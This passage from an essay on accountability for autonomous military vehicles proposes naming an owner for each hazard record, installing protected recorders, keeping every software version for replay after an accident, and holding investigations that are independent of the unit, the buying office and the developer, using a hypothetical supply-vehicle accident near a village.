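Command with firm limits seems the better standard for the supply vehicle, because it fits what a commander can do on a track where communications are jammed. An escort vehicle that might shoot people should meet the stricter standard of control, because approval given afterwards cannot undo a wrong shot.

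### Naming an owner for each risk

The Army's investigators at Bagram found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for watching the bomber. Naming a person as the owner of each hazard record helps to prevent this confusion. If the supply vehicle's record for loss of positioning had belonged to "the software team", everyone on the team could have assumed that somebody else had read the simulation log.

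The owner should be one person with the authority to delay an update or suspend the runs, and the unit should name a replacement whenever that person changes jobs. A junior engineer who can only raise concerns by email would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Naming an owner establishes who has to act on a warning and explain what happened, but that person is not necessarily to blame, because even a careful owner can miss an unusual fault.

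### Recorders and saved software

The NTSB could reconstruct the seconds before the Uber crash because the car had recorded what its software detected. The supply vehicle needs a similar recorder, protected against fire and impact. It should store the video, raw satellite signals, estimated position, speed, every command and the state of the monitor, all timestamped by the same clock. Video at 5 megabits per second for the whole 44-minute trip takes about 1.7 gigabytes, so there is little reason to keep only the final minute.

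In the village case, the recording would show the count restarting and the vehicle taking the wrong fork, but not whether the commander's decision was reasonable or what the developer knew. The enemy might capture the recorder and learn the route, so the unit should encrypt the recording with a key that investigators can get without the developer's permission.

The developer must also keep every version of the software the vehicle has used, along with its settings, maps, trained network and training data. Investigators can then feed the recorded signals into the versions from before and after an update. If the old version orders the vehicle to a waiting point and the new one does not, the update is very probably the cause. The comparison becomes less reliable after the orders differ, because the old version would have sent the vehicle somewhere else and its sensors would have recorded different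 things. Even a perfect replay would not show whether the developer should have found the fault in testing.

### Independent investigation

Hencely based much of his suit against Fluor on the Army's investigation of the Bagram bombing, but the Army itself had approved the bomber to work on its base. The Army's findings about Fluor may well be right, though an outside body would have been more convincing about the Army's share of the blame.

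The people who investigate the supply vehicle should come from outside the unit, the buying office and the developer. They need the right to seize the recorder and software, question the officials who accepted the risk, and publish their findings unless there is a good security reason not to. At least one of them should be able to read the code, so that they don't have to rely on the developer to explain any mistakes it made.

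The army should keep this safety investigation separate from any prosecution. An engineer who expects to go to prison may not admit to having skimmed the log, so the same error could remain in the other vehicles. Confidential interviews can help, but the army should not use them to withhold the recordings or test results from a court. The family should also get a clear account of what happened, even if nobody is charged.

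Good investigators can establish that the count restarted, that nobody tested a flickering signal, and that the developer cut two days from the tests to meet a deadline. They cannot prove that two more days would have revealed the fault, or decide whether faster deliveries to soldiers under fire were worth the added risk to the village. Officials made the judgement about risk when they approved the runs, and they should have to defend it in public.
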